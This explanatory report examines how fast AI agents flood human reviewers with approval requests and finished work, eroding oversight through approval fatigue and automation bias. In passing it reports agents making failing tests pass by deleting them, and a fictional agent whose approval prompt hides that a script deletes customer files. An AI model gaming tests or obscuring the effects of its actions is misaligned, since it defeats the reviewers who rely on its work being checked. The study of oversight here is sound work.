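# Human overload from high-speed AI agents inside organisations, and how to design teams that avoid it

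## What does it mean for AI agents to overload people?

AI agents overload people when they send them more questions, approval requests and finished work than they can properly deal with. This happens in organisations that give agents to their developers, accountants, lawyers or support staff. The agents work far faster than anyone can answer them, but somebody still has to decide what they may do and whether their results are right. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI company's own workforce, describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. Some overloaded people fall behind. Others keep up by approving things without reading them, so a check that managers, customers and regulators rely on stops working without anyone noticing.

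### Agents and their pace

In this report, an agent is software that runs on an AI model and uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no instruction between steps. The word has no agreed definition, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in February 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by a loop in which the software plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent fixing an invoicing program might read the code, change a file, run the tests, find that one fails and change the file again, all within a few minutes.

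The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. It can include an approval gate, a point where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. An escalation is any case in which an agent or its software passes a decision to a person instead of settling it automatically. A gate forces an escalation each time the agent reaches it, but an agent can also escalate without one, for instance by asking which of two customers with the same surname an invoice belongs to. A reviewer is anyone who has to answer the request or check the work afterwards, whatever their job title.

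Offices have always coped with new colleagues' questions and drafts because each colleague is one person, goes home in the evening and has reasons to hold back. Writing a message takes time, and asking too often is embarrassing, so most people first try to find the answer themselves or save up several questions for one conversation. This protects everyone else's attention. One employee can start ten agents at once, which run through the night and can each produce a two-page question in seconds, without the effort or embarrassment that limits a colleague. An Anthropic employee's words became the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's report in the magazine Fortune, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026).

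Agents are also bad at signalling what matters. An engineer in the Anthropic study compared them to someone who announces an unopened juice box with the same urgency as a bleeding finger. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects the remark to a paper on human-machine teamwork from more than twenty years ago, which argued that an automated team member needs a model of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without one, Hochstein argues, agents cannot judge when it is appropriate to interrupt. The person receiving their requests must therefore open each one to find out whether it matters, which adds to that person's work.

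### Three kinds of demand

Agents ask for permission or information while they are still working. Each request may take only seconds to answer, but the requests are frequent, and the agent can't continue until someone answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that careful reviewing defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Much of this volume results from vendors' design choices. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares research proposals with five commercial agents, found that the commercial products rely heavily on asking the user. Often the only alternative they offer is to have a second AI model approve requests, and the user may have little or no control over that model.

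A short request can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, and the prompt shows none of that code. The reviewer would have to read the script to judge the request properly.

Finished work, such as a changed program, a contract summary or a budget forecast, arrives once the agent has stopped. There are fewer of these items, but each takes much longer to review, and how long depends on the field. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors tend to surface quickly because a program can check the output, whereas legal work needs assessment by a qualified practitioner. Careful reading does not always reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58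 companies, includes the case of a chief investment officer who discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. The case is taken here from Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. Proofreading would not have found the error, because the reviewer had to know what the current assumptions were.

Messages and tickets also reach staff who never started an agent, for example in legal, finance or IT. Managers can easily miss this load if they only count the people who use agents. Wilmers and colleagues mention agents that move through the company's chat channels and schedule meetings, so agents can already reach other staff directly. Huxiu describes one version of the problem, called the "Claude grenade", in which a few heavy users send the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions or have Claude email the entire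 company. One recipient told colleagues in the group chat that they would not be reading the AI emails. People sent these messages, so the example is only indirect evidence about agents that write to other departments on their own. In both cases, though, a message takes much less time to send than to read. Huxiu's illustrative figures, which are not measurements, are a few seconds for the sender and ten minutes or more for the reader.

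### One morning at an invented company

Tolland Pumps, an invented manufacturer with 200 employees, shows how the three demands combine. At nine o'clock Ines, a developer, starts four agents on four jobs in the company's web shop. Each agent stops about every three minutes for permission to run a command, change a file or download something, so Ines gets a request roughly every 45 seconds while trying to do her own work. By half past nine she has answered forty requests, all harmless. She then clicks "allow" on the forty-first, a request to run a clean-up script. The prompt includes the script's name but not the fact that it deletes a folder of customers' technical drawings.

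At ten, the first two agents finish. They have changed about 2,000 lines of code across 31 files. Tom must check the changes before they go live, and he has a meeting in forty minutes. The summary at the top is clear and well written, and the automated tests pass. Tom reads the summary, looks at three of the files and approves the changes.

Ruth, the company's lawyer, has never started an agent, but overnight a sales manager's agent compared the contracts of eleven distributors and sent the legal inbox a separate question about each, all marked urgent. One concerns a liability clause that lapses on Friday, while the other ten could wait a month. Ruth takes the questions in order and spends about twenty minutes reading each contract carefully. By noon she has answered four between her other duties, and the question about the Friday clause is ninth in the list. The sales agent and the sales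 manager are both still waiting for her answer.

People are overloaded when their review load exceeds their reviewer capacity. Review load is the number of requests and outputs that reach a reviewer in a period, multiplied by the time each needs. Reviewer capacity is the load a person can sustain while still judging each item properly. Ruth's eleven questions make a load of three hours and forty minutes, which is more than her three-hour morning. If Ines needs a minute to read a request properly, her forty requests take forty minutes to read, but they arrive within thirty. She is overloaded too, although to an observer only Ruth seems to be.

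### Stalled work and empty approvals

Ruth's overload is a growing queue. The delay costs money and annoys people, and she may reach the one urgent item too late. But everybody can see the queue. The inbox shows seven open questions, the sales manager complains, and eventually someone hires help, changes the process or switches the agent off.

Ines's queue is empty, she responds quickly and her agents rarely stand idle, so any report on the morning's productivity would show her ahead of Ruth. But she has stopped exercising the judgement that the approval gate was meant to obtain. The software logs her click on the forty-first request exactly as it logged the first, as permission from a named person, and other people rely on that log. A manager gives the agents wider access because a person approves each step, and an auditor counts the control as present. After the drawings disappear, investigators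 find Ines's name on the approval. Empty approval is the safety problem of the two, because a stalled agent does nothing until someone answers, whereas an agent with a reflexive approver goes ahead with the harmful action and the log shows that a human consented.

Rules for AI rely on such records. The usual name for the arrangement is "human in the loop", meaning that people check, correct or make decisions as part of a system's operation. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) emphasise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable. They note that the user of an agent must both get their own task done and supervise the software that does it. Wanting to finish the task gives the user a reason to approve the agent's work quickly.

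Approval fatigue and automation bias can both make an approval unreliable. With approval fatigue, reviewers check less carefully after many requests and eventually approve by reflex. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Ines suffers from fatigue, since she would probably have questioned the clean-up script if it had come at nine. Tom is closer to automation bias, because he had only one package to check and relied on a confident summary instead of reading the code, though his meeting also contributed. Sending fewer requests may cure fatigue without making reviewers less trusting of the machine.

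In a survey, Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. The sample came from professional contacts and online forums, so the percentages can't be generalised to office workers as a whole.

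Skimming can be a sensible way to ration attention. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and it makes sense for a reviewer to approve harmless reads quickly to save effort for deletions. Skimming fails when a dangerous request looks ordinary, as the clean-up script did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved everything automatically, some by switching on a "YOLO mode" that lets every action through, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. These reports cannot show how often such approvals end badly, but they do show that people using agents approve actions without reviewing them or without enough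 information to judge them.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because an attentive person would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Salerno and colleagues cite a rate of 93% for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The better test is how people respond to requests they should refuse. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority had a human's explicit approval. People can approve such actions because they are tired, trust the machine or misunderstand the request, and the log looks the same in every case. Reid and colleagues, who call the condition "oversight saturation", warn that it can be present long before any particular failure gets through.

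Visible overload also tends to turn into hidden overload. If Ruth's manager tells her to clear the legal inbox by the end of the day, she can do it by spending only two minutes on each contract.

### Too little to do

People also stop judging properly when a system rarely needs them. This is underload, and its cause is the opposite of overload's. Suppose an agent at Tolland Pumps matches incoming payments to invoices and asks Farid in finance for a decision about once a fortnight. For months the answer is obvious. Then a request comes that is wrong, and Farid approves it because he has had so little to do with the matching that he no longer remembers how it works.

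Mitchell and colleagues trace this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, and the less ready the operator is when the system fails. Their evidence that the same happens with AI agents is still limited, and their argument rests mostly on the older automation research. The newer evidence includes developers' own accounts of tedious supervision and research describing programmers as mentally distant from the code they must review.

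Cutting the number of requests helps only up to a point, because people can also be underloaded. Fewer interruptions would help Ines, but only one a fortnight would put her in Farid's position. Overload and underload can also occur together. A reviewer who clicks through forty trivial prompts in half an hour has too many requests to read and almost nothing to think about.

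## How much of people's time do agents already take?

Tolland Pumps is fictional, and measurements from real companies are harder to find. Most of them count how long agents run, how much they write or how many code changes they submit. Few count the minutes people spend answering agents and checking their work. The most complete numbers come from Anthropic, whose agents now write far more than its employees could read, but even there we have to infer how much of the working day people spend on agents.

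### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Wilmers and colleagues' October 2026 study of Anthropic draws on personnel records, logs of AI use, counts of what people in different jobs produced, staff surveys, chat messages, calendars, interviewers' score sheets for job applicants, and interviews with 17 employees. Researchers rarely get this much internal data on one company, but these researchers work for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays doubts that outside academics expressed to the Guardian about the motives behind the study and its framing, ahead of an expected stock-market listing. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the study, points out that Anthropic released only totals and charts, so outsiders cannot redo the calculations.

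By August 2026, the agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one. The researchers added up the time agents spent generating text and using tools, including any helper agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For the staff, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. If people there work 50 hours, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8. 凤凰网's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that agents also run in parallel, so three agents that each run for an hour count as three hours, and six times the hours need not mean six times the output. It also doesn't mean six times the supervision, because one agent may run tests for an hour and need its owner for a minute, while another spends the same hour on a muddled request and needs its owner throughout.

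The researchers also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They took the tokens (the word fragments that models produce) from employees' interactive sessions, counted each as three quarters of a word, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein compares the results for four of the departments with a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
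|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last row works out at about 6.4 million words per person per week, which would take more than 400 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and a week has only 168. Nobody needs to read all of that. Much of an engineer's share is likely to be code and running commentary, and a reviewer can often judge the result without the steps that led to it. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and someone checking a liability clause or a change to a payment system reads much more slowly. The table therefore measures volume, and could overstate or understate the time that proper checking would take. It does show that engineers at Anthropic leave most of what their agents write unread, so it matters most that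 they choose well what to read.

Employees have responded by building tools and routines for managing their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, and it includes writing reusable instructions, planning jobs for several agents, having one agent review another and setting up dashboards. One engineer has an assistant that sorts through requests from other agents. Another gave a team of agents a performance review and discussed with them where their communication had gone wrong.

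The researchers measured meta-work by having an automatic classifier judge a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%, according to Hochstein. Bot Mutiny wrongly reports the 22% as a share of employees' time. A session can last two minutes or most of a day, and people also work outside Claude, so meta-work could take much more or much less than 22% of their week.

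Some meta-work also saves attention later. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, reports that Anthropic's written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, and argues that each one saves people from answering the same question again. Fortin writes for a company that sells software for handling agents' requests. The argument is plausible, but a count of sessions can't show how much of the time spent managing agents reduces the need to manage them later.

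Fortin also retells a story from the study about a person whose name appeared on a months-old document about company merchandise. Agents kept asking this person for T-shirts and mugs long after the person's responsibilities had changed. Unlike the "Claude grenades" that people throw at their colleagues, these requests came from agents that had chosen whom to ask. Each request probably took a few seconds to deal with, but the person had no agent to switch off. A count of only the requests that agents send to their own users would have missed these.

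### Waiting agents and busy people

In the study, agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, a newsletter article about the study, found this more striking than the fall in junior hiring. The figure doesn't prove that people are overloaded, because agents could wait just as long for people who have plenty of time.

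Suppose Ines runs one agent, which works for two minutes and then asks a question. She is busy with something else and looks in eight minutes later. The agent has waited for 80% of the time, and Ines has spent a few seconds on it. Now suppose she runs five such agents, and each question takes her two minutes to answer properly. A round of all five takes ten minutes, during which each agent works for two minutes and waits for eight. The agents again wait for 80% of the time, but Ines has no free time. If she adds a sixth agent, a round takes twelve minutes and waiting rises to 83%, but she answers no more questions per hour than before.

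The two cases differ in utilisation, the share of Ines's available time that incoming requests take up, which is close to zero in one and 100% in the other. A company that wants to know whether its staff are overloaded has to measure how much of their time requests take up, and the agents' waiting time is a poor substitute.

A waiting agent is also not necessarily a problem. Hochstein notes that the paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, but an agent paused over lunch costs very little unless a customer or another team is waiting for the result. Managers who see the 80% as waste may press people to answer faster, which people can do most easily by reading less.

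The interviews are better evidence of overload than the waiting time, because the employee who described an army of Claudes and the engineer with the juice box were both talking about their own attention. But seventeen people can't show how common this is in a company that, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, has more than 3,500 employees. Fortin mentions that IBM researchers heard similar complaints when they interviewed developers elsewhere. The researchers call the condition "vibing fatigue" and say its causes include the stream of permission requests and the effort of switching between tasks.

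Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth and its hiring in non-technical roles explain part of this, but the increase was still 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. People may now be using meetings to make the decisions that agents can't. Meetings also leave less time for checking agents' work, so review capacity may have shrunk while agents' output grew.

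### More output, and code that lasts as long

The evidence that agents produce something useful is stronger than the evidence on how much of people's attention they take. Dominguez lists changes in output per person at Anthropic since December 2025. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes), data scientists ran 3.1 times as many queries, legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts, and salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals.

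Dominguez trusts the figure for commits least. A commit can hold one corrected word or a thousand new lines, and an agent may save its work more often than a person would. The averages also compare different groups of people, because the company tripled in size within a year and hired proportionally fewer junior engineers. The average engineer may therefore have been more experienced at the end. Sales also depend on how much customers already want the product.

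Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The statistical model treats each engineer's output in a given month as the sum of four things:

output = the engineer's usual level + the effect of that month on everyone + the effect of adoption + chance

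The model adjusts for each engineer's usual output, which removes lasting differences between people, such as experience. It also adjusts for the month, which removes anything that affected all engineers at once, such as a big product launch. The resulting estimate is how much more an engineer produced after adopting agents than the pattern of the others would predict. Output rose sharply after adoption.

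This is much better than comparing company averages, but the engineers chose when to start. Someone may take up agents in the same month that they move to a project with a lot of routine code, and the model would count the whole increase as an effect of the agents. 박정환 notes that the researchers acknowledge this limit. The 74 who did not take up agents may also have had work poorly suited to them.

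To check whether the extra code was worth keeping, the researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that people wrote by hand, matching it by person, month and folder. For both kinds, they measured how much engineers deleted within 90 days, how much they removed while fixing bugs and how often they formally reverted (undid) a change. They also counted signs of hasty work, such as notes saying that something still needs fixing. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account, reports no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of code in how much engineers deleted or reverted.

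This is evidence against the view that agents mostly produce rubbish for others to clear up. The matching is careful, since an engineer who writes sloppy code is compared only with themselves. But engineers revert only the faults that someone notices. If they read agent-written code less closely than their own, some of its faults will survive the 90 days, and the measure will count that code as sound. Even at an equal revert rate, more commits mean more repairs. If engineers revert 2% of commits and the number of commits rises from 100 to 510, they have about ten to find and undo instead of two.

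### Who checks the code

Programmers normally submit changes as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the changes become part of the main program. Review load is easiest to observe in code review because the software records when somebody opens, comments on and approves each request. Most of the large datasets belong to companies that sell tools to programmers.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, published the best-known estimate in its 2025 report *The AI Productivity Paradox*. It calculated from the records of more than 10,000 developers that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. Review time in such data usually means the time until approval, including the hours when a request sits unread. The increase is therefore a sign of queues and doesn't show how much longer anyone spent reading. Teams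 that adopt AI eagerly may also differ from other teams in ways unrelated to AI, and the tools of 2025 were much weaker than today's.

Newer figures come from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, which sells its own coding agent. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that the company's automated reviewer has done over 60 million reviews, after growing tenfold in less than a year, and that more than one in five code reviews on the site now involve an agent. These figures count machine reviews, so they indicate how much code is arriving but don't measure how much human time it takes. The guide gives a better idea of human time in its ten-minute routine for a person reviewing an agent's pull request. It also notes that a developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. If each session produces one pull request, reviewing them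 all would take someone else two hours, assuming nothing is wrong.

Agents' work often has problems, and GitHub describes several that make review slower than it looks. Some agents get a failing test to pass by removing it, so a reviewer can't rely on a green tick as Tom did at Tolland Pumps. An agent may also miss the point of a reviewer's detailed comments, so that the pull request stalls after two or three rounds. This happens most with large changes that come without a plan, so GitHub recommends asking for a breakdown before reading further.

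*More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 academic study that GitHub also summarises, found that agent-written code contains more redundancy per change than human-written code, for example a new function that repeats what an existing one does. It also adds more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. Yet reviewers felt better about approving it. The code looked clean, and reviewers could see its faults only by checking how it fitted the rest of the program.

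This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about reverted code, because the two studies measured different things. A duplicated function works, so nobody has a reason to revert it within 90 days. The extra work comes later, when someone has to correct the same mistake in four places. The reviewers' favourable impression makes Anthropic's result harder to interpret, because people would rarely revert code whether it was good or merely looked good.

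### What developers say about their own time

For an earlier study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and they had to supervise or check the rest.

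Most people reported spending slightly less time on a given kind of task and getting much more done. But some reported spending considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, and said this was because they had to find bugs, clean up afterwards and work to understand code they had not written. The people who saved time seem to have chosen tasks whose results they could check quickly. One engineer praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which is a good rule for deciding what to give an agent.

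Engineers also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as small tools or extra tests, would not have happened otherwise. This extra work is useful, but somebody has to check it. A company that expects agents to free up its reviewers may find that the time saved goes into producing more work to review.

The study's usage logs show that Claude Code went from about 10 consecutive actions without human input to about 20 within six months, so a given amount of agent work interrupted people about half as often. The total number of interruptions falls only if people run fewer than twice as many actions. By August 2026, with six agent hours to each human hour, they were running far more than that, but there is no comparable count of how often agents stopped for human input that month.

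All the productivity figures in the 2025 survey are people's own estimates. Anthropic cites an experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI had sped them up. People may be just as poor at estimating how long they spend checking agents' work, because they do it in short stretches through the day and few record when they stop their own work to do it.

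### Outside software

For other professions there are hardly any logs, so nearly all the evidence is self-reported. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a project that used an AI model to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, reports that concerns about trust and reliability came up in 79% of the interviews with scientists. A mathematician said that after verifying the AI's output, "it basically ends up being the same time". For this person, AI replaced time spent doing mathematics with about as much time spent checking it. The interviews date from late 2025, and stronger models may now make fewer errors, but someone who can't tell in advance which results are wrong still has to check them all.

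Glean, which sells AI assistants to companies, surveyed workers about what it calls "botsitting". *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026) summarises the complaint that AI helps people deliver faster but they then spend hours every week fixing the problems it causes. Glean has a commercial interest in this result, since companies worried about unreliable AI tools are likely customers for better ones. The hours are also the workers' own estimates, and checking a chatbot's draft differs from supervising an agent that acts by itself.

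In a 2026 survey of American workers, the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, introduced the term "AI brain fry" for symptoms such as mental fog, headaches and difficulty making decisions. Among those who used AI at work, 14% reported these symptoms. They were more common among people who worked with many AI tools at once, who also felt less productive than people with only a few. This fits the idea that supervising several systems wears people out. But the survey took answers at one point in time, and an impossible workload might lead someone both to use more tools and to feel exhausted. People who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks, however, reported less burnout.

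The interviews at 58 companies that Anthropic published in November 2026 give a broader picture of what happens to the time AI saves. All the companies use Claude, so firms that never tried it, or tried it and gave up, are missing. Huxiu reports that among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, and in 1% people got more rest. So at these companies the saved hours mostly turn into more work, some of which someone will need to check.

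The interviews also show why reports of saved time are hard to trust. One executive found that employees were hiding how much AI helped them because they wanted to spend the ten hours they saved each week walking their dogs. Staff who expect to be given more work if they become more efficient have a reason to understate their savings, while managers who have paid for the software have a reason to overstate them. Huxiu adds that some supervisors use AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask people in real time why their efficiency has dropped. A reviewer monitored this way appears to be performing worse whenever they read a contract slowly.

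Some companies built automation that worked and then stopped using it. According to 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), the reasons included objections from staff, an uneven distribution of work and a lack of supporting arrangements. One law firm went back to its manual process. These cases show that a tool that should save time can still fail because of who has to do the remaining work, though they don't show that checking agents took too long.

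## What does research say about information overload and interruptions?

Usage logs record how much agents produce, but not how a long queue or a stream of questions affects a person's judgement. Researchers were studying those effects well before AI agents existed. Organisation theorists have written since the 1970s about firms where information arrives faster than anyone can use it, and psychologists have measured how many mistakes people make when interrupted in laboratory experiments. Nearly all of this work deals with messages from other people.

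### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 talk, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage, along with his conclusion that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon urged his friends to add the time they spent reading the New York Times to its price, and the result alarmed them, although they kept their subscriptions.

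The same calculation applies to an agent's questions. If an hour of Ruth's time costs Tolland Pumps £60, the three hours and forty minutes she spent on contract questions cost £220, however little the company paid to run the agent that wrote them.

Simon thought that organisations usually overlook this demand on people's attention when they buy technology. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, describes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever there was a lot of world news. The ministry replaced the machines with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with more of them. A company that uses agents to clear a backlog of programming jobs may likewise move the backlog to the people who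 check the code.

Simon argued that a new computer system or department reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it sends out less information than it receives in their place, or, in his words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, a consultant's commentary on the talk, quotes his two ways of achieving this. A system can receive and store information that people would otherwise have to receive, or it can turn what comes in into something that takes less time to read. Simon wanted designers to start from how much information a system would keep away from people, and he considered their usual practice of starting from what it would supply backwards.

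Suppose an agent at Tolland Pumps reads 300 supplier emails a week, which staff used to read at a minute each, and sends staff 20 questions that take five minutes each to answer. It has replaced 300 minutes of work with 100. A second agent reads server logs that nobody ever looked at and also sends 20 five-minute questions, so it adds 100 minutes of work a week. Much of what agents do is like this second case. For example, 27% of the Claude-assisted work by Anthropic's engineers would otherwise never have been done, so it replaced nothing that anyone used to read. The log-reading agent may still be worth having if one of its questions exposes a break-in, because Simon's test measures only the demand on attention, not the value of the information.

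Two other speakers at the event raised objections that matter for the design of agents. The political scientist Karl Deutsch said that attention is a series of operations. A person has to notice something, keep track of it, interpret it, decide on a response, carry it out and learn from the result, which takes memory as well as focus. If an agent reads everything and passes on a one-line question, its reviewer doesn't have to notice the issue but still has to interpret the question, and may no longer know enough to do so, like Farid with his fortnightly payment query. Deutsch also wanted some redundancy, with more than one route for information through an organisation, so that no single bottleneck could block it. That conflicts with Simon's advice, since two people reading the same thing use twice the attention. Caulfield partly agrees with Deutsch and thinks Simon trusted technology far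 too much.

The economist Martin Shubik warned that full information can leave people less protected. He said that ordinary shareholders gain little from complete accounts, and that a swindler can easily fool them with financial details and footnotes they don't understand. An AI agent can have the same effect without bad intentions. Tom received 31 files, a summary and a set of test results, which was so much material that he was likely to rely on the summary.

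### When the exceptions pile up

In *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974), Jay Galbraith described how companies come to need more decisions than their managers can make. He defined a task's uncertainty as the gap between the information it requires and the information the organisation already has. Rules cover the cases that someone foresaw. Employees refer other cases to their manager, which works well as long as these exceptions are rare. As uncertainty increases, more exceptions reach managers, until they can't keep up.

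Escalation from agents works the same way. The agent's instructions cover the ordinary cases, and a person receives the rest. Galbraith's theory therefore predicts that a company will overload its reviewers if it gives its existing agents less predictable work and changes nothing else.

He saw two general responses, each with two forms. An organisation can reduce the information it has to process, either by allowing slack, such as later deadlines or bigger budgets, or by creating self-contained units that have all the skills they need and rarely consult anyone else. Or it can raise its capacity to process information, either by investing in computers and assistants to digest information for managers or by letting people in different departments settle matters directly instead of going through their bosses. At Tolland Pumps, slack would mean telling the sales manager that contract questions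 take a week, while a self-contained sales team would have its own lawyer.

Galbraith added that an organisation that chooses none of these gets slack anyway through lower performance, as projects take longer or quality falls. This describes both Ruth's queue and Ines's unread approvals, neither of which a manager at the company decided on. Galbraith's point also suggests that a company should choose which standard it is prepared to lower. With agents, that is often speed, because they cost little while they wait.

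The theory is weak where it recommends investing in information systems, because such a system raises a manager's capacity only if it passes Simon's test. A dashboard that gives the manager forty more charts to read each morning fails that test.

William Ocasio focused on how information reaches people rather than how much of it there is. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argued that what a firm does results from how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. People act on the issues they focus on, which depend on their situation and on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships steer issues towards particular people and procedures.

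On this view, the liability clause that lapses on Friday is ninth in Ruth's list because of how the company has arranged its legal inbox. All the questions arrive in one place, she takes them in order, and any sender can mark a message as urgent. A more diligent lawyer would also have found the clause in ninth place. Agents also partly direct people's attention when they choose whom to ask and how urgent to make the question sound. The Anthropic agents that kept requesting T-shirts from someone who no longer handled merchandise were relying on an old document to decide what that person should attend to.

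Ocasio's approach is now standard in strategy research. Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, say the approach defines strategy as the pattern of an organisation's attention. By this definition, a company whose senior staff start spending their mornings answering agents has changed its strategy, even if nobody meant to.

Simon, Galbraith and Ocasio offer ways of thinking about the problem that can explain a great deal after the event. They don't say how many requests an hour are too many, or how much worse a decision becomes when the number doubles. To find out, researchers had to vary the amount of information people received and measure what they did with it.

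### Do decisions get worse with more information?

In the best-known account of information overload, decision quality follows an upside-down U as the amount of information grows. Someone with no information can only guess. Decisions improve as information is added, level off, and then get worse once there is more than the person can process.

Limited time alone can explain why the curve flattens, but not why it falls. Tom has forty minutes before his meeting. If a changed file takes four minutes to check, he can check ten properly, while all 31 would take just over two hours. But he could check ten thoroughly and ignore the others, and he would do no worse on those ten than if he had received only ten. The curve falls only if the extra files do some harm, for instance because Tom spends time sorting through them, picks the wrong ten or skims all 31 at 77 seconds each. How bad overload is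 therefore depends on whether people can tell what to leave out, which is harder when agents announce everything with equal urgency.

The curve comes from *Human Information Processing* (1967) by the psychologists Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert. They argued that the complexity of people's thinking rises with the demands of the environment up to a point and then drops. Complexity here means how many separate aspects of a situation people take into account and how well they connect them. Later writers often drew the same curve with the accuracy of decisions on the vertical axis, which is a different claim, because a person under pressure may consider fewer aspects of a problem and still get it right.

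Consumer researchers tested the claim about accuracy in the 1970s and soon disagreed about the results. Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn varied the number of brands shoppers chose from and the amount of information on each, then checked whether the shoppers picked the brand that best matched their stated preferences. They reported in 1974 that too much information led to worse choices. J. Edward Russo objected the same year that the best brand is harder to pick from a larger set simply because there are more wrong answers. Someone choosing at random finds the best of four brands 25% of the time and the best of twelve only 8% of the time. The number of correct choices can therefore fall even when shoppers use the information well. By 1984 Jacoby had concluded that people can be overloaded but generally stop looking for information before that happens.

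This reassuring conclusion applies poorly to approval gates, because his shoppers were free to stop and a reviewer who must approve every item is not. Reviewers can only cut the work short by reading less of each item.

Charles O'Reilly studied overload in real workplaces. In *Individuals and Information Overload in Organizations* (1980), he used questionnaires to compare employees who felt they had too much information with employees who felt they had too little. The overloaded employees were more satisfied but performed worse. If this is right, asking reviewers whether they would like more context from their agents is a poor way to find out whether it helps them. But the study can't establish that the information caused the poor performance, because people who struggle with their work may look for more information. O'Reilly also measured whether people felt overloaded rather than how much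 information they received, and two people who receive the same messages can feel differently about them.

Eppler and Mengis (2004), in *The Concept of Information Overload*, reviewed about thirty years of such research from organisation science, marketing, accounting and information systems. They organised overload's definitions, causes, effects and countermeasures into one framework that features the inverted U prominently. Their review is the usual reference for the curve, but it does not combine the results into an average effect, so it gives no estimate of where the curve turns or how steeply it falls.

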